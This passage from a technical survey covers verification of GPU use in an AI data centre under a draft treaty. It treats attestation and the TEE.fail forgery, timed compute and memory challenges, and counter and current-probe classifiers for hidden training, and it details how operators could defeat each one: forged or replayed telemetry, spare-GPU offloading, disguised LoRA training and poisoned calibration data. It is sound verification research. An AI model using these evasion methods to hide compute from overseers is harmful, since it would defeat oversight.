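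The design in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* puts the GPU's report inside the CPU's and adds details of the server, which makes it harder to copy an encrypted disk to another machine and start it there. Kostal (2026), in *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, drafts a standard format for such combined results on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so that a customer can confirm that the CPU, virtual machine and GPUs belong together before releasing a key. This binding stops an operator who can only mix and match genuine reports. It fails against TEE.fail, because the attacker can forge the signature that binds the reports together.

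Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is one of two newer schemes that add a second source of evidence. Each server generates an identifier when a provider installs it, and the provider signs a statement that the identifier belongs to its fleet. The CPU includes the identifier in every report, and the verifier checks it against the signed statement. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement, which offers a way to recover from a stolen key. The tools for the scheme had not shipped at the time of Ritual's 2026 review.

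*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component with its own key. The design compares overlapping measurements from the TPM and the confidential virtual machine, and accepts them only if both come from the same chassis. It also limits response times to detect the delay caused by a relay to a distant machine. Unlike Intel's scheme, it also checks the hypervisor, but it is harder to integrate.

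Both schemes trust the cloud provider to keep the machines physically safe. In the inference-only data centre, the provider is the operator under inspection, so its endorsement of its own servers would be worthless. A regulator could take over that role and endorse only machines its inspectors had seen.

Accepting one report from each registered CPU would at least make cheating more laborious, because a single stolen key would no longer be enough. At eight GPUs per server, the data centre has 1,250 servers, so the operator would have to extract 1,250 keys to fake the whole site. At 15 minutes each, that would take one set of equipment about 13 days of continuous work, plus the time to install it in each server. A determined operator could do that, and would need far fewer keys to hide the 1% of computing that matters under the draft treaty.

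Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that an operator could also carry an endorsed machine out of the building, and it would keep producing valid evidence until the endorsement expired or someone updated the inventory.

### Memory that resists the attack

Encryption that changed with every write would have defeated TEE.fail, because the observer would never have seen the same ciphertext twice. An integrity check alone would not have stopped the attack, which only reads the bus, though it would help against attacks that modify memory. A secure design therefore needs both, as well as protection against an attacker who restores old data.

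Chuang and colleagues think that offering this for a terabyte of memory needs more research. It would be the best technical solution because it requires no trust in the building's owner. The weakness is in the CPU's memory, so an operator could in principle replace the host servers and keep the far more expensive GPUs, whose own memory a cheap interposer can't reach.

### Guards, cages and seals

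Until such CPUs exist, the main defence is to keep people away from the hardware. According to the Ritual piece, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An interposer attack there would require several people to bring in equipment, fit it to a running machine and take the data out, and any of them might reveal the attack.

These arrangements protect customers from intruders and rogue employees. They give a verifier much less protection, because the guards work for the operator, and an operator that is a state can choose people who won't talk.

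The verifier therefore needs barriers of its own, such as locked cages or the tamper-evident casings that flexHEG proposes. To stop a bus attack, the casing has to enclose the CPU and its memory as well as the GPU. If inspectors found that someone had opened it, they would have to discard every report the machine had issued since the last inspection, because a stolen key remains useful after the interposer is removed.

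In an existing data centre, the operator may have extracted keys years before the first inspector arrived, and a seal would then protect a machine that was already compromised. Intel's endorsement scheme suggests a way around this. Inspectors could seal the server, order a factory reset, and only then endorse the new identifier, so that reports forged under the old identity would no longer pass. Repairs would need similar treatment, because replacing a faulty memory module means opening the casing.

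Seals offer the most protection available for today's GPUs, but they require on-site inspection, so the check can no longer be done remotely. They also don't protect against a vendor that certifies false keys.

### Several keys and open designs

Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across more keys. A verifier could require signatures from hardware made by different companies, preferably in different countries, so that no single maker could get a false report accepted. The TPM in Rezabek and colleagues' scheme is a step in this direction, although they still assume that both the CPU and the TPM are sound.

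The Ritual author makes a related point about running the same job on several operators' machines. Each added operator strengthens the evidence about correctness, because one honest operator is enough to reveal another's false result. Adding operators also weakens secrecy, because the data can leak from any of them that holds it. For the data centre, this favours the random reruns of logged jobs described earlier, which would catch false entries even if their signatures were valid.

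Another proposal is to keep each chip's secret key from everyone, including the vendor. A physically unclonable function derives the key from tiny, random manufacturing differences, so the vendor doesn't need to generate and install one. The vendor or someone else still has to certify that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and the chip could still leak the keys it derives if it stored them in poorly encrypted memory.

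Open designs would let outsiders check for such mistakes and for back doors. Gloria Z names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square as established open silicon projects, and notes that some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. These projects show that at least the root of trust doesn't have to be secret. But a published design doesn't prove that the factory built the chip to match, and Gloria Z considers fabrication and the supply chain still quite opaque. Apple has taken the opposite approach with its private AI servers, controlling the hardware from manufacture to operation. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that outsiders therefore can't verify the hardware themselves.

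## Inferring GPU use from timed computing and memory challenges

Compute-based telemetry infers GPU use from how quickly a GPU answers a verifier's timed challenges. The GPU answers late if other work is using its circuits or if the data needed for the challenge has left GPU memory. An operator who steals a signing key can forge attestation reports, but the key does not make its GPUs any faster.

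Every challenge includes a fresh nonce, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance. Ideally, the verifier can also check an answer with far less computation than was needed to produce it. The hardest part is finding a task that the operator cannot complete faster by using another method.

### Timing as a way to establish trusted code

Security researchers first used timing to check the software on CPUs and small sensors. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to NVIDIA's A100, an Ampere GPU without an enclave. Its program computes a checksum over its own code while using every register and all 108 of the A100's multiprocessors, the GPU's main computing units. An attacker who changes the program either gets a wrong checksum or has to run extra instructions, which take more time because no circuits are idle. If the right checksum arrives in time, the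 program and the verifier establish a shared secret key, and the program then accepts only commands authenticated with that key.

The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds, and expected an unmodified program to exceed it about once in 200 runs. They then added one no-op instruction to the loop, which repeats 100,000 times. The fastest run of the modified program took 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit, so the check detected the change.

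That result came from a version of the program that does not modify its own code as it runs. Self-modification protects against an attacker who runs an altered copy while computing the checksum over the original. When the researchers added it, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak speed because it kept waiting for new instructions to load, leaving gaps that an attacker could use. Another version restored full speed, but a CPU then needed more than eight minutes to check a 12-second run. SAGE has therefore not yet combined self-modification and full-speed execution with a practical checking time.

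SAGE also needs a trusted clock close to the GPU. The verifier's program runs in an Intel SGX enclave on the same machine, where the delay over the PCIe link is only about half a microsecond. Anyone who can attach an interposer can now break SGX with the WireTap or TEE.fail attacks. An operator with a forged SGX report could run a fake verifier and invent the timings. The 2022 preprint of *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues) assumed an attacker with physical access to the machine but not to the GPU chip. The published version protects only against remote attackers who change software, and it assumes that the GPU's model and clock speed are known, although an operator under inspection controls both.

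### Searching for a hash

Monfared and colleagues use no enclave and trust neither the host nor the GPU. They aim only to tell whether a GPU is busy, not what code it runs. Their four challenges load different parts of the GPU.

One challenge is a proof of work, the kind of puzzle that Bitcoin miners solve. The verifier sends a random salt and a timestamp. The GPU tries one input after another until the hash of the salt and the input falls below a target value, and the verifier checks the solution by computing a single hash. The hash function, Argon2id, makes every attempt fill and reread about a megabyte of memory. Thousands of parallel attempts therefore load the GPU's memory as well as its CUDA cores, which do general arithmetic. This memory requirement also makes it harder to build a special chip that solves the puzzle faster.

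If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the GPU makes R attempts a second, it finds solutions at an average rate of

λ = R × p

and the time to a solution follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. A GPU that has searched for a minute without success is no closer to a solution than one that has just started, so an operator cannot save up progress. The drawback is that a single solve time says little about the GPU. Even an idle GPU takes more than twice its average time on about 14% of puzzles.

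### How many answers the verifier needs

The verifier therefore averages over many rounds. It subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay from each time and accepts the GPU's performance if

mean round time ≤ 1/λ_min

where λ_min is the lowest acceptable rate of solutions. With exponentially distributed times, the average of n rounds has a relative standard error of 1/√n. After 100 solutions this is 10%, so a 20% slowdown amounts to two standard errors. After 25 solutions it would amount to only one, which chance alone often produces.

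This rule has a flaw. A GPU that works at exactly the minimum rate fails it about half the time through bad luck. In an appendix, Monfared and colleagues give a better test, which accepts the GPU if the total time S for n solutions satisfies

S ≤ χ²(2n, 1 − α) / (2λ_min) + n × t₀

Here α is the chance of rejecting a GPU that just meets the minimum, t₀ is the network allowance, and χ² is the (1 − α) quantile of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. They suggest setting α between 1% and 10% and using at least about 20 solutions.

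With α at 5% and 20 solutions, a GPU passes this test if its measured average time is no more than 39% above the limit. With 100 solutions the margin falls to 17%, but a GPU whose true average is 20% above the limit would still pass about four times in ten. Cutting that to 5% of the time would require about 330 solutions, which take about seven minutes at the average of 1.3 seconds per puzzle that the researchers measured on an H100. Even then, if all 10,000 GPUs in the inference-only data centre ran at the minimum rate, about 500 would fail each round by chance and need another test.

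### Squaring in sequence

A verifiable delay function avoids most of this randomness. The verifier supplies a number N, the product of two secret primes, a starting value g and a count T. The GPU squares g, squares the result, and so on T times, always keeping only the remainder after division by N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring depends on the previous result, so more cores do not make a single chain faster. The GPU runs hundreds of chains in parallel to fill its CUDA cores. Anyone who knew the two primes could compute a chain's final result without doing every squaring, so the operator must not learn them.

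The verifier doesn't have to repeat the squarings. A hash of the inputs determines a prime q, and the GPU also returns the proof π = g^⌊2^T/q⌋ mod N, where the brackets mean rounding down. The verifier computes the remainder r of 2^T divided by q, which is quick, and checks that

π^q × g^r = y (mod N)

This holds because q times ⌊2^T/q⌋, plus r, equals 2^T.

On a T4, a small data-centre GPU from 2018, 256 chains of about a million squarings each took 5.216 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. Twice as many squarings took 10.28 seconds, and four times as many took 20.36 seconds. A single run would be enough to detect a 20% slowdown, whereas the hash puzzle needs hundreds of solutions.

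But the verifier must run enough chains to saturate the GPU. With too few, a hidden job could run on the idle cores without delaying the answer. The squarings also don't use the tensor cores, the circuits that handle AI's matrix multiplications.

### Multiplying matrices

Monfared and colleagues replace the hash attempts with matrix products to load the tensor cores. The GPU expands the verifier's seed into two pseudorandom n × n matrices, A and B, and computes C = AB. It then hashes the seed with C. If the hash is below the target, which happens with probability 2^−d for difficulty d, the GPU returns C and the attempt number. Otherwise, it derives new matrices from the next seed and tries again.

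Recomputing C would cost the verifier as much as it cost the GPU for that attempt. Freivalds' algorithm checks it more cheaply. The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. Both are matrix-vector products, so a round takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³. If C is wrong, the two results still agree with a probability of at most one half. After k rounds with fresh vectors, the chance of accepting a wrong C is at most

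2^−k

With k = 5, as in the experiments, this is 1 in 32. For matrices with 32,768 rows, five rounds take about 1/2,000 of the arithmetic of the full product.

The guarantee holds for exact arithmetic. Tensor cores normally round their results, so a correct C can fail an exact comparison. The verifier must either use modular arithmetic or accept small differences, but a tolerance that is too loose might let an operator use a faster, less precise number format.

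The size of C is a practical obstacle. With 32,768 rows and four bytes per entry, C fills 4.3 gigabytes and takes over three seconds to send at ten gigabits a second, which is longer than the GPU takes to solve the puzzle. In the general procedure that Monfared and colleagues describe, the GPU returns only a short hash, but Freivalds' algorithm requires the whole matrix. The GPU could perhaps send the hash first to stop the clock, then send the matrix.

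The reported timings also do not match the puzzle's description. At difficulty 10, the puzzle should take 1,024 attempts on average. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it needs about 0.07 seconds for one product of this size, or 72 seconds for all the attempts. The measured average was 1.3 seconds. Either the tested puzzle required less work per attempt than the description implies, or it used another scale of difficulty. The timings may still reveal competition for the GPU, but a verifier could not use them to calculate how much arithmetic the GPU did.

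### Reading a block of GPU memory

The fourth challenge, the residency test, tests where data is. It works as follows:

1. The verifier fills a large part of GPU memory with random data, which the operator cannot compress.
2. After a random wait, it sends the GPU fresh nonces.
3. The GPU scrambles the block with a mask that depends on the nonces and runs many instances of Argon2id on it. Each read depends on the results of earlier ones, so the GPU cannot fetch the data in a convenient order.
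4. The GPU combines all the results into one short hash. The verifier checks the hash and the time.

If the block has left GPU memory, the GPU has to read it over the PCIe link to the host. The extra delay is about

ΔT ≈ S/B

where S is the amount of data the GPU reads and B is the speed of the link. Monfared and colleagues used a block of 60 gigabytes on an H100 and ran 550 tests. The answers took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in host memory, and the two sets of times did not overlap. The difference remained clear over a remote network and when the GPU had touched the data shortly before the test.

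An H100's link usually runs at about 64 gigabytes a second, so reading all 60 gigabytes over it would add 0.94 seconds. A gap of 350 milliseconds corresponds to about 22 gigabytes, so the test presumably reads only part of the block. If the reads are spread evenly, an operator who moves a tenth of the block out of GPU memory would add about 35 milliseconds, which a verifier could still detect over a steady network.

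In the experiments, the wait between tests was equally likely to be any length from zero to 120 seconds, so the safest time for an operator to misuse the memory is right after a test. If the operator moved the block out for five seconds after every test, the next test would arrive before the block was back about 4% of the time. At an average of one test a minute, that would cause about 60 late answers a day. The operator would also gain little, since moving 60 gigabytes out and back takes almost two of the five seconds.

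Checking the hash takes more resources here than for the other challenges. The verifier needs its own copy of the block, or a secret seed from which to regenerate it, and has to run the same Argon2id computation. It can do this in advance because it chooses the nonces. For 10,000 GPUs with a different block each, the blocks total 600 terabytes.

### Competing language models

Monfared and colleagues tested whether the challenges reveal other work by running them alongside language models on the same GPU. Mean times for the sequential squarings and the matrix puzzle were as follows:

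| Competing model and the GPU memory it used | Squarings on a T4 | Matrix puzzle on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.13 s | 2.26 s |
| TinyLlama, 2 GB | 6.87 s (+34%) | 3.00 s (+33%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 9 GB | 9.25 s (+80%) | 3.80 s (+68%) |
| Llama 2, 12 GB | 6.04 s (+18%) | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 48 GB | Not tested | 4.69 s (+107%) |

Every model caused a clear delay. On the H100, larger models caused longer delays, but on the T4, the model that used the most memory delayed the squarings least. The researchers attribute this to the models' programs using different circuits, with some running mainly on tensor cores and others on CUDA cores. The hash puzzle, tested on the T4 with TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-7B, slowed down more with Qwen2.5-7B, the larger model.

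In the residency test, the two smaller models fit alongside the 60-gigabyte block. Qwen2.5-72B did not, because the H100 in this experiment had 96 gigabytes of memory, so part of the block spilled into host memory and the answers came noticeably later.

The competing jobs seem to have been inference throughout, so the experiments don't show how training would affect the timings. The jobs also didn't react to the challenges, whereas a hidden job probably would. An operator could pause its training run as soon as a challenge arrived, answer at full speed, and resume. Pausing the arithmetic takes very little time, so short computing challenges at random moments would catch only a careless operator. This is presumably why the three computing challenges run continuously. The residency test can run occasionally, because an operator that has moved the block out cannot bring it back quickly enough.

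### What the challenges cost

Monfared and colleagues compared the challenges' overhead while a language model generated text continuously for ten minutes. The three continuous challenges raised the GPU's power draw, took up memory, and slowed the model noticeably. Some slowdown is unavoidable because these challenges detect the model by competing with it for the GPU's resources. A verifier can reduce the overhead by sending easier or less frequent puzzles, but then has to wait longer for a reliable result.

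The residency test added almost no power draw and barely slowed the model, because the GPU was free between tests. But it occupies the memory permanently. A block of 60 gigabytes takes three quarters of a standard H100's memory and leaves 20 gigabytes for the permitted work, which is too little for most large models. In the inference-only data centre, the operator would have to spread each model over several times as many GPUs. A smaller block would disrupt the permitted work less but leave more room for hidden work.

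Twenty gigabytes of free memory on each GPU may be enough for a violation. The residency test limits memory but not arithmetic, so between tests all the computing units are available for any workload that fits in the free memory. Across 10,000 GPUs, that memory adds up to 200 terabytes. Training a model with a trillion parameters takes roughly 16 terabytes for the weights and optimiser data, plus working space. Splitting the model into such small pieces would slow training, but the GPUs would still pass every residency test.

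The December 2025 research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* explores a stricter version, in which the verifier fills almost all of the GPU's memory with random data and sends questions so close together that the GPU has time for nothing else. This would show that the GPU is doing no other substantial work. For cases where the operator may run a permitted model, the note sketches a way to disguise the computation cryptographically so that the operator cannot reuse the memory. With known methods, the disguise would require an enormous amount of extra computing.

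The note also covers an operator who moves data to disk or lets the CPU answer the challenges. It describes the defence against the CPU as doubtful for an H100's specifications and recommends trying matrix multiplication, where GPUs have a bigger advantage. Nobody has tested the scheme on a real GPU, and the note warns that it probably contains major errors. According to the note, the problem may not be worth solving in software, since two rival countries could put their GPUs in a shared data centre and have technicians from both sides set up each server.

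### What a late answer leaves open

Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds for their experiments, so there are no error rates. Well-separated averages on a test machine do not show how often the method would give wrong results in a working data centre, where temperatures, clock speeds and network traffic vary. Their results also suggest that calibration would be difficult. In two plots of the matrix puzzle with the same matrix size and difficulty and no competing model, the average time is 1.3 seconds in one and 2.3 seconds in the other, a bigger difference than running TinyLlama made.

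A more basic problem is that the verifier can't tell from a late answer what else was running. The GPUs in the inference-only data centre are supposed to be busy, so an honest operator's answers would be late too. The verifier would have to know how much delay the permitted inference causes and look for delay beyond that. For example, if the job log records inference taking up 60% of a GPU, the verifier might expect continuous challenges to run at 40% of full speed and treat any shortfall as a sign of undeclared work.

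But in the T4 experiments, different models delayed the same challenge by very different amounts, so the verifier would need a separate baseline for each permitted model, and probably for each level of user demand. An operator could also choose a hidden job that uses circuits the current challenge doesn't use. Running several types of challenge together would make that harder, but would add correspondingly more overhead.

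Completeness requires even more precision, because the verifier can leave only about 0.3% of the data centre's yearly capacity unexplained. With 100 solutions from each of 10,000 GPUs, random variation in solve times gives the average over the whole data centre a standard error of 0.1%. The main obstacle is the baseline, which would have to be just as accurate. An error of even 1% in the expected effect of inference would hide a prohibited run.

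These limits make the computing challenges more useful for GPUs that the operator has declared idle. The expected delay is then zero, and the verifier can measure the baseline on the machine under inspection. The operator also loses no revenue, although it still pays for the electricity.

### Identifying the GPU that answered

An answer that arrives on time may still come from the wrong machine, so Monfared and colleagues use small rounding differences to tie the answer to a type of GPU. GPUs of different models add numbers in different orders and use different programs for the same operation, so their results differ slightly in the last digits. The GPU runs a fixed series of calculations in several arrangements and records the deviations. A hash of these deviations is the key used to scramble the memory block in the residency test. A GPU of another model would produce a different key, and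 therefore a wrong answer, unless it spent extra time imitating the right model.

Two H100s should produce the same key. The researchers describe the link as not secure, and the evidence for it comes from earlier work on numerical deviations. If the calculations and their inputs never change, an operator could record the key on one H100 and use it on any other hardware. The deviations depend partly on NVIDIA's software libraries, so an update to them might change a GPU's fingerprint even when its operator is honest.

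A verifier may be able to recognise individual chips by their memory delays. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured how long each multiprocessor takes to read from different places in memory. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the delays typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, and every map of delays was almost identical to the first. A verifier could therefore map the delays without interrupting the GPU's work.

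The maps also show the type of GPU. On an H200, the multiprocessors form two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's part of memory takes 31 cycles longer. A B200 has two joined chips with 74 active multiprocessors each, and reading from the other chip's memory takes 30 cycles longer. The older V100 shows no such division.

Alpay and Alpay could tell an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. But these are different products, and the researchers rely on earlier studies for the claim that chips of the same model differ enough to be told apart. They argue that a map of a chip's delays would reveal an operator who forwards a challenge to another GPU, because the other chip has its own pattern. That works only if the map is genuine, and an operator who controls the host could measure the registered chip's map once, add a little noise, and present it whenever the verifier asks. Alpay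 and Alpay limit their claims to cooperative hosts.

### An operator with spare identical GPUs

Monfared and colleagues accept in their threat model that an operator may pass a challenge to another GPU of the same model. This defeats the computing challenges for a verifier who wants to know what one particular GPU is doing. A spare H100 answers as fast as the registered one would if it were idle, while the registered one keeps training. Forwarding the challenge within the building adds well under a millisecond to an answer that takes seconds. Using a spare GPU 1,000 kilometres away adds only about ten milliseconds, which is less than the normal variation in squaring times on the T4.

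The hash and matrix puzzles are the easiest to offload, because the operator can divide the attempts among any number of GPUs and their speeds add up. Two half-idle GPUs find solutions as fast as one fully idle GPU. Sequential squaring is harder to divide because extra GPUs cannot speed up a single chain, but the operator can still split a batch of 256 chains among several GPUs or give the whole batch to one spare GPU.

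SAGE is better protected against this. Ivanov and colleagues attest all the GPUs in a server one after another, starting with the fastest, and keep control of each so that it cannot help the next. They rely on network delay to protect against help from GPUs elsewhere. But the time limit in their experiment was about 2.3 milliseconds above the average, and a network round trip to the next rack takes much less than that. They suggest adjusting the number of iterations so that the network delay exceeds this margin, which would be hard inside a single data centre.

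How many spare GPUs an operator needs depends on how many the verifier challenges at once. If the verifier tests 100 of the 10,000 GPUs at a time, a pool of 100 idle GPUs can answer every challenge while the other 9,900 run any workload. If it tests all 10,000 together, the operator has to supply the computing of 10,000 idle GPUs. To keep 1,000 registered GPUs training, it would need 1,000 unregistered ones to answer in their place, and it could have trained on those instead. Simultaneous challenges show that the operator is devoting at least 10,000 GPUs' worth of computing to the answers, but not that it has no more. They would also halt all permitted inference, and the operator could resume training once the challenges ended.

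The residency test is harder to cheat with spare GPUs because a spare must already store a registered GPU's block to answer for it, and must keep the block because the next test could come at any moment. A standard H100 has room for only one 60-gigabyte block, so freeing the memory of 100 registered GPUs would tie up the memory of 100 spares. An H200 has room for two blocks, so it could stand in for two H100s if the operator had copied the H100's numerical fingerprint. The verifier must give every GPU a different block. Otherwise, a single spare could answer for any of them, and a small pool of spares could cover the whole building as long as the tests came at different times.

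## Recognising training from built-in counters and from power draw

A timed challenge can show that a GPU is busy, but not whether it is training a model. In two studies from 2026, researchers looked for signs of training in passive readings of a working GPU. Rahman and Tajdari used the GPU's built-in counters, while Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe that belongs to the verifier.

### Why training leaves a trace

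Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, but that ratio is little help to a verifier who doesn't know the number of tokens. A snapshot of how much arithmetic the GPU does per byte of memory traffic is not much more help. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and in 101 of them this figure fell within the range for training.

One cause of the overlap is prefill, the stage of inference in which a language model reads the whole prompt at once. Prefill is a large forward pass, and arithmetic limits its speed, as it does for most of a training step. In decode, the next stage, the model generates one token at a time, and memory speed limits generation.

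Training is more recognisable by the rhythm of its power draw. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the current stays fairly level during the forward and backward passes of each step, then dips briefly and deeply during the optimiser update. The phases also differ in how fast the current fluctuates, most clearly below 200 hertz. When many GPUs train together, they all stop computing about once a second to exchange results, which adds a slower rhythm.

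### Nine counters, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 covered idle GPUs and work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

They cut the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each. These include averages and spreads, how regularly the power draw repeats, and how memory use grows at the start of a job. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then classifies each window. The version meant for deployment first separates AI from other work, then separates training from inference. The second stage ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so an operator cannot disguise a job just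 by copying the levels of another.

With data from all nine GPU models pooled, the forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well. The method also carried over to new hardware, with accuracy above 99% every time the researchers trained the forest on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth.

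Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% figure covers 1,396 runs. At least 413 of these must have been disguised, because the study had only 983 undisguised runs, yet the paper introduces the figure as a baseline without disguises. The forest was not trained on these disguised runs, but it was normally trained on others that used the same disguise.

### Disguises the classifier had not seen

In each of five rounds, the researchers invented ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on them. This produced 20 families of disguises. Some change how hard the GPU works or how much memory it uses, some imitate other programs, and some mix training with inference or spread it over several GPUs. In the last round, the researchers could study the previous round's classifier when designing disguises.

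The retrained classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on. To test it on new ones, Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises at a time out of the training data and ran the classifier on that family.

| Families left out | Average detection |
|---|---|
| Four that use several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Fourteen that use one GPU | 59–100%, with a mean of 93.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 87.4% |
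| LoRA, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 42.6% |

The mean is 95.2% for the first 18 families and 92.2% for all 20. Gargiulo and Kulp later called 98.2% the mean for unseen disguises, but that is the pooled figure.

Even 92.2% may be too favourable, because it weights every family equally, whereas a real operator would pick the one that worked best. Rahman and Tajdari compare their last round to a case in which a developer infiltrates the regulator and steals its classifier. But they published their classifier so that others could attack it, and if a regulator deployed it unchanged, a developer would not need to steal it.

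The results for several GPUs are encouraging because large models need many, but they come from single servers with at most eight GPUs and from training models of up to 70 billion parameters. The disguises also all ran through PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework. An operator that wrote its own low-level GPU programs would have more control over what the counters show.

### Forged and replayed readings

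These detection rates assume that the readings are real, but an operator who controls the driver can forge or replay them. Forging them takes some care, because the nine series must vary together in a believable way. It is easier to replay an hour of permitted inference while the GPU trains, and every feature then looks right because the data came from a GPU running inference.

An independent power meter makes replay harder. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop machine with a meter at the wall socket. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt reported by the GPU corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall, so a replayed recording would have to match the hidden job's real power draw. The meter also revealed activity outside the GPU. The rest of the machine drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts under several disguises that kept the CPU busy.

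### What detailed performance counters add

Unlike the nine readings, which describe the GPU from the outside, performance counters record events inside it, such as instructions executed and memory accesses, and could show which program is running. NVIDIA disables them in confidential computing mode, and reading them can be very slow. WAVE, a system from Xu and colleagues (2026), reads 24 counters to tell families of inference workloads apart. Rahman and Tajdari put its accuracy at 87–93% and its overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. That slowdown might be acceptable for spot checks but not for continuous monitoring.

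*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses performance counters to check whether a program has run as intended. It records four counters during a trusted run, with markers between the small GPU programs that make up a job, and later compares each stretch with its trusted recording. Four mismatches in a row raise an alarm. On a V100, this caught 95% of attacks that skipped part of a neural network, with 2% false alarms. In another test, where the attacker redirected a program to malicious code, false alarms averaged 9% and reached 25% for a sorting program that finished too quickly to give more than about 20 readings.

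To get more readings, Almusaddar and colleagues propose building the comparison into the GPU. In simulation, this slowed programs by 4.6% on average, but the simulated GPU was a small, old design. They also assume the attacker is a remote user who cannot tamper with the counters. A verifier could use the same idea to check that a GPU is running the declared inference program, if the operator could not tamper with the counters or the trusted recordings.

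### A probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measure current outside the GPU, so they do not rely on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised workloads on one H200. These cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. Another 680 recordings contain disguised training.

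Their classifier, also a two-stage random forest, uses 30 features of the current's fluctuations but not their overall size. It separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Accuracy was still almost 95% when the sampling rate was cut from ten million to about 38,000 samples a second.

The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training. For each one, the table gives the 95% interval for detection across the 17 models and the range of reductions in training speed across four of them.

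| Disguise | Detected with no disguised examples | Detected after seeing the other three disguises | Loss of training throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimiser update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the GPU | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| The same, with an extra detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

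LoRA is hard to detect because its update takes up only about 1% of the recording, which barely changes features calculated over all five seconds. The extra rule therefore looks for the dip itself. It computes

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current ÷ median current)

and flags a deep dip if slow fluctuations dominate it. The second condition is there to exclude moments when the GPU is merely idle. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold just high enough that no inference or non-AI recording in their collection triggered the rule. The absence of extra false alarms on those recordings therefore proves nothing, and on recordings they had kept out of the calibration the rule did add some.

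A training run takes 1.4 times as long if it loses 28% of its throughput, and 3.3 times as long if it loses 69%. The 100 undeclared GPUs that could reach the draft treaty's ceiling in 116 days at full speed would then need between about 160 and 380 days, a significant delay but one that a patient operator could accept.

### The same detectors on new recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain only prefill, whereas a chatbot spends much of its time in decode. Kimpson recorded prefill and decode, along with idle time and training, for 23.4 hours on the same type of H200 and with the same kind of probe. He then applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers.

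The two classifiers disagreed. The one trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but it also labelled every window of honest prefill as training. The one trained without them flagged only 2.4% of prefill, but missed one of the three hidden runs completely. The comparison is not exact, because Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters and his equipment sampled more slowly. Still, an inspector would face similar differences at any new site, and the classifiers would not flag them.

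His alternative needs no examples of training. The operator declares its workloads, the verifier records the current while each one runs, and a model learns what those recordings look like. Any current that doesn't match them raises an alarm. This check flagged at least 99.9% of windows with hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. In a test that imitated continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds.

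An alarm then means undeclared work, which is not necessarily training. Harmless scientific computing set off the alarm almost continuously. The method suits an agreement that requires the operator to declare everything, but a data centre that serves many models under changing load would need recordings of them all. The recordings also have to come from several days, because with a short reference from a single session, the detector flagged 29% of ordinary decode on other days.

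Someone could also weaken the monitor by tampering with the recordings used to prepare it. Kimpson uses one set to teach the model and another to set the alarm threshold. When he added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings, the monitor stopped detecting one of the hidden runs and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. It still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test with a known training run would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors would have to make sure that nothing else runs during the recordings, and then test the monitor with several kinds of hidden training.

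### Counters and probe compared

| | Built-in counters | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Nine quantities, once a second | One quantity, up to ten million times a second |
| Access | Software on the host | The supply cable of each GPU |
| Cost | Almost no slowdown, but trustworthy readings need new protection in the GPU | No load on the GPU, but an instrument for each one and probably permanent on-site monitoring |
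| Tampering | The operator can forge or replay readings in software | The operator has to reshape the workload or get at the probe |
| Hardware tested | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | One H200 |

Recording 10,000 GPUs at full speed, at two bytes a sample, would produce 200 gigabytes of data a second. The lower rate of 38,000 samples a second would reduce this to under one gigabyte a second, which a computer on site could analyse. Supplying enough probes is a bigger problem, because a verifier who could afford only 100 would have to keep moving them or leave most GPUs unmonitored.

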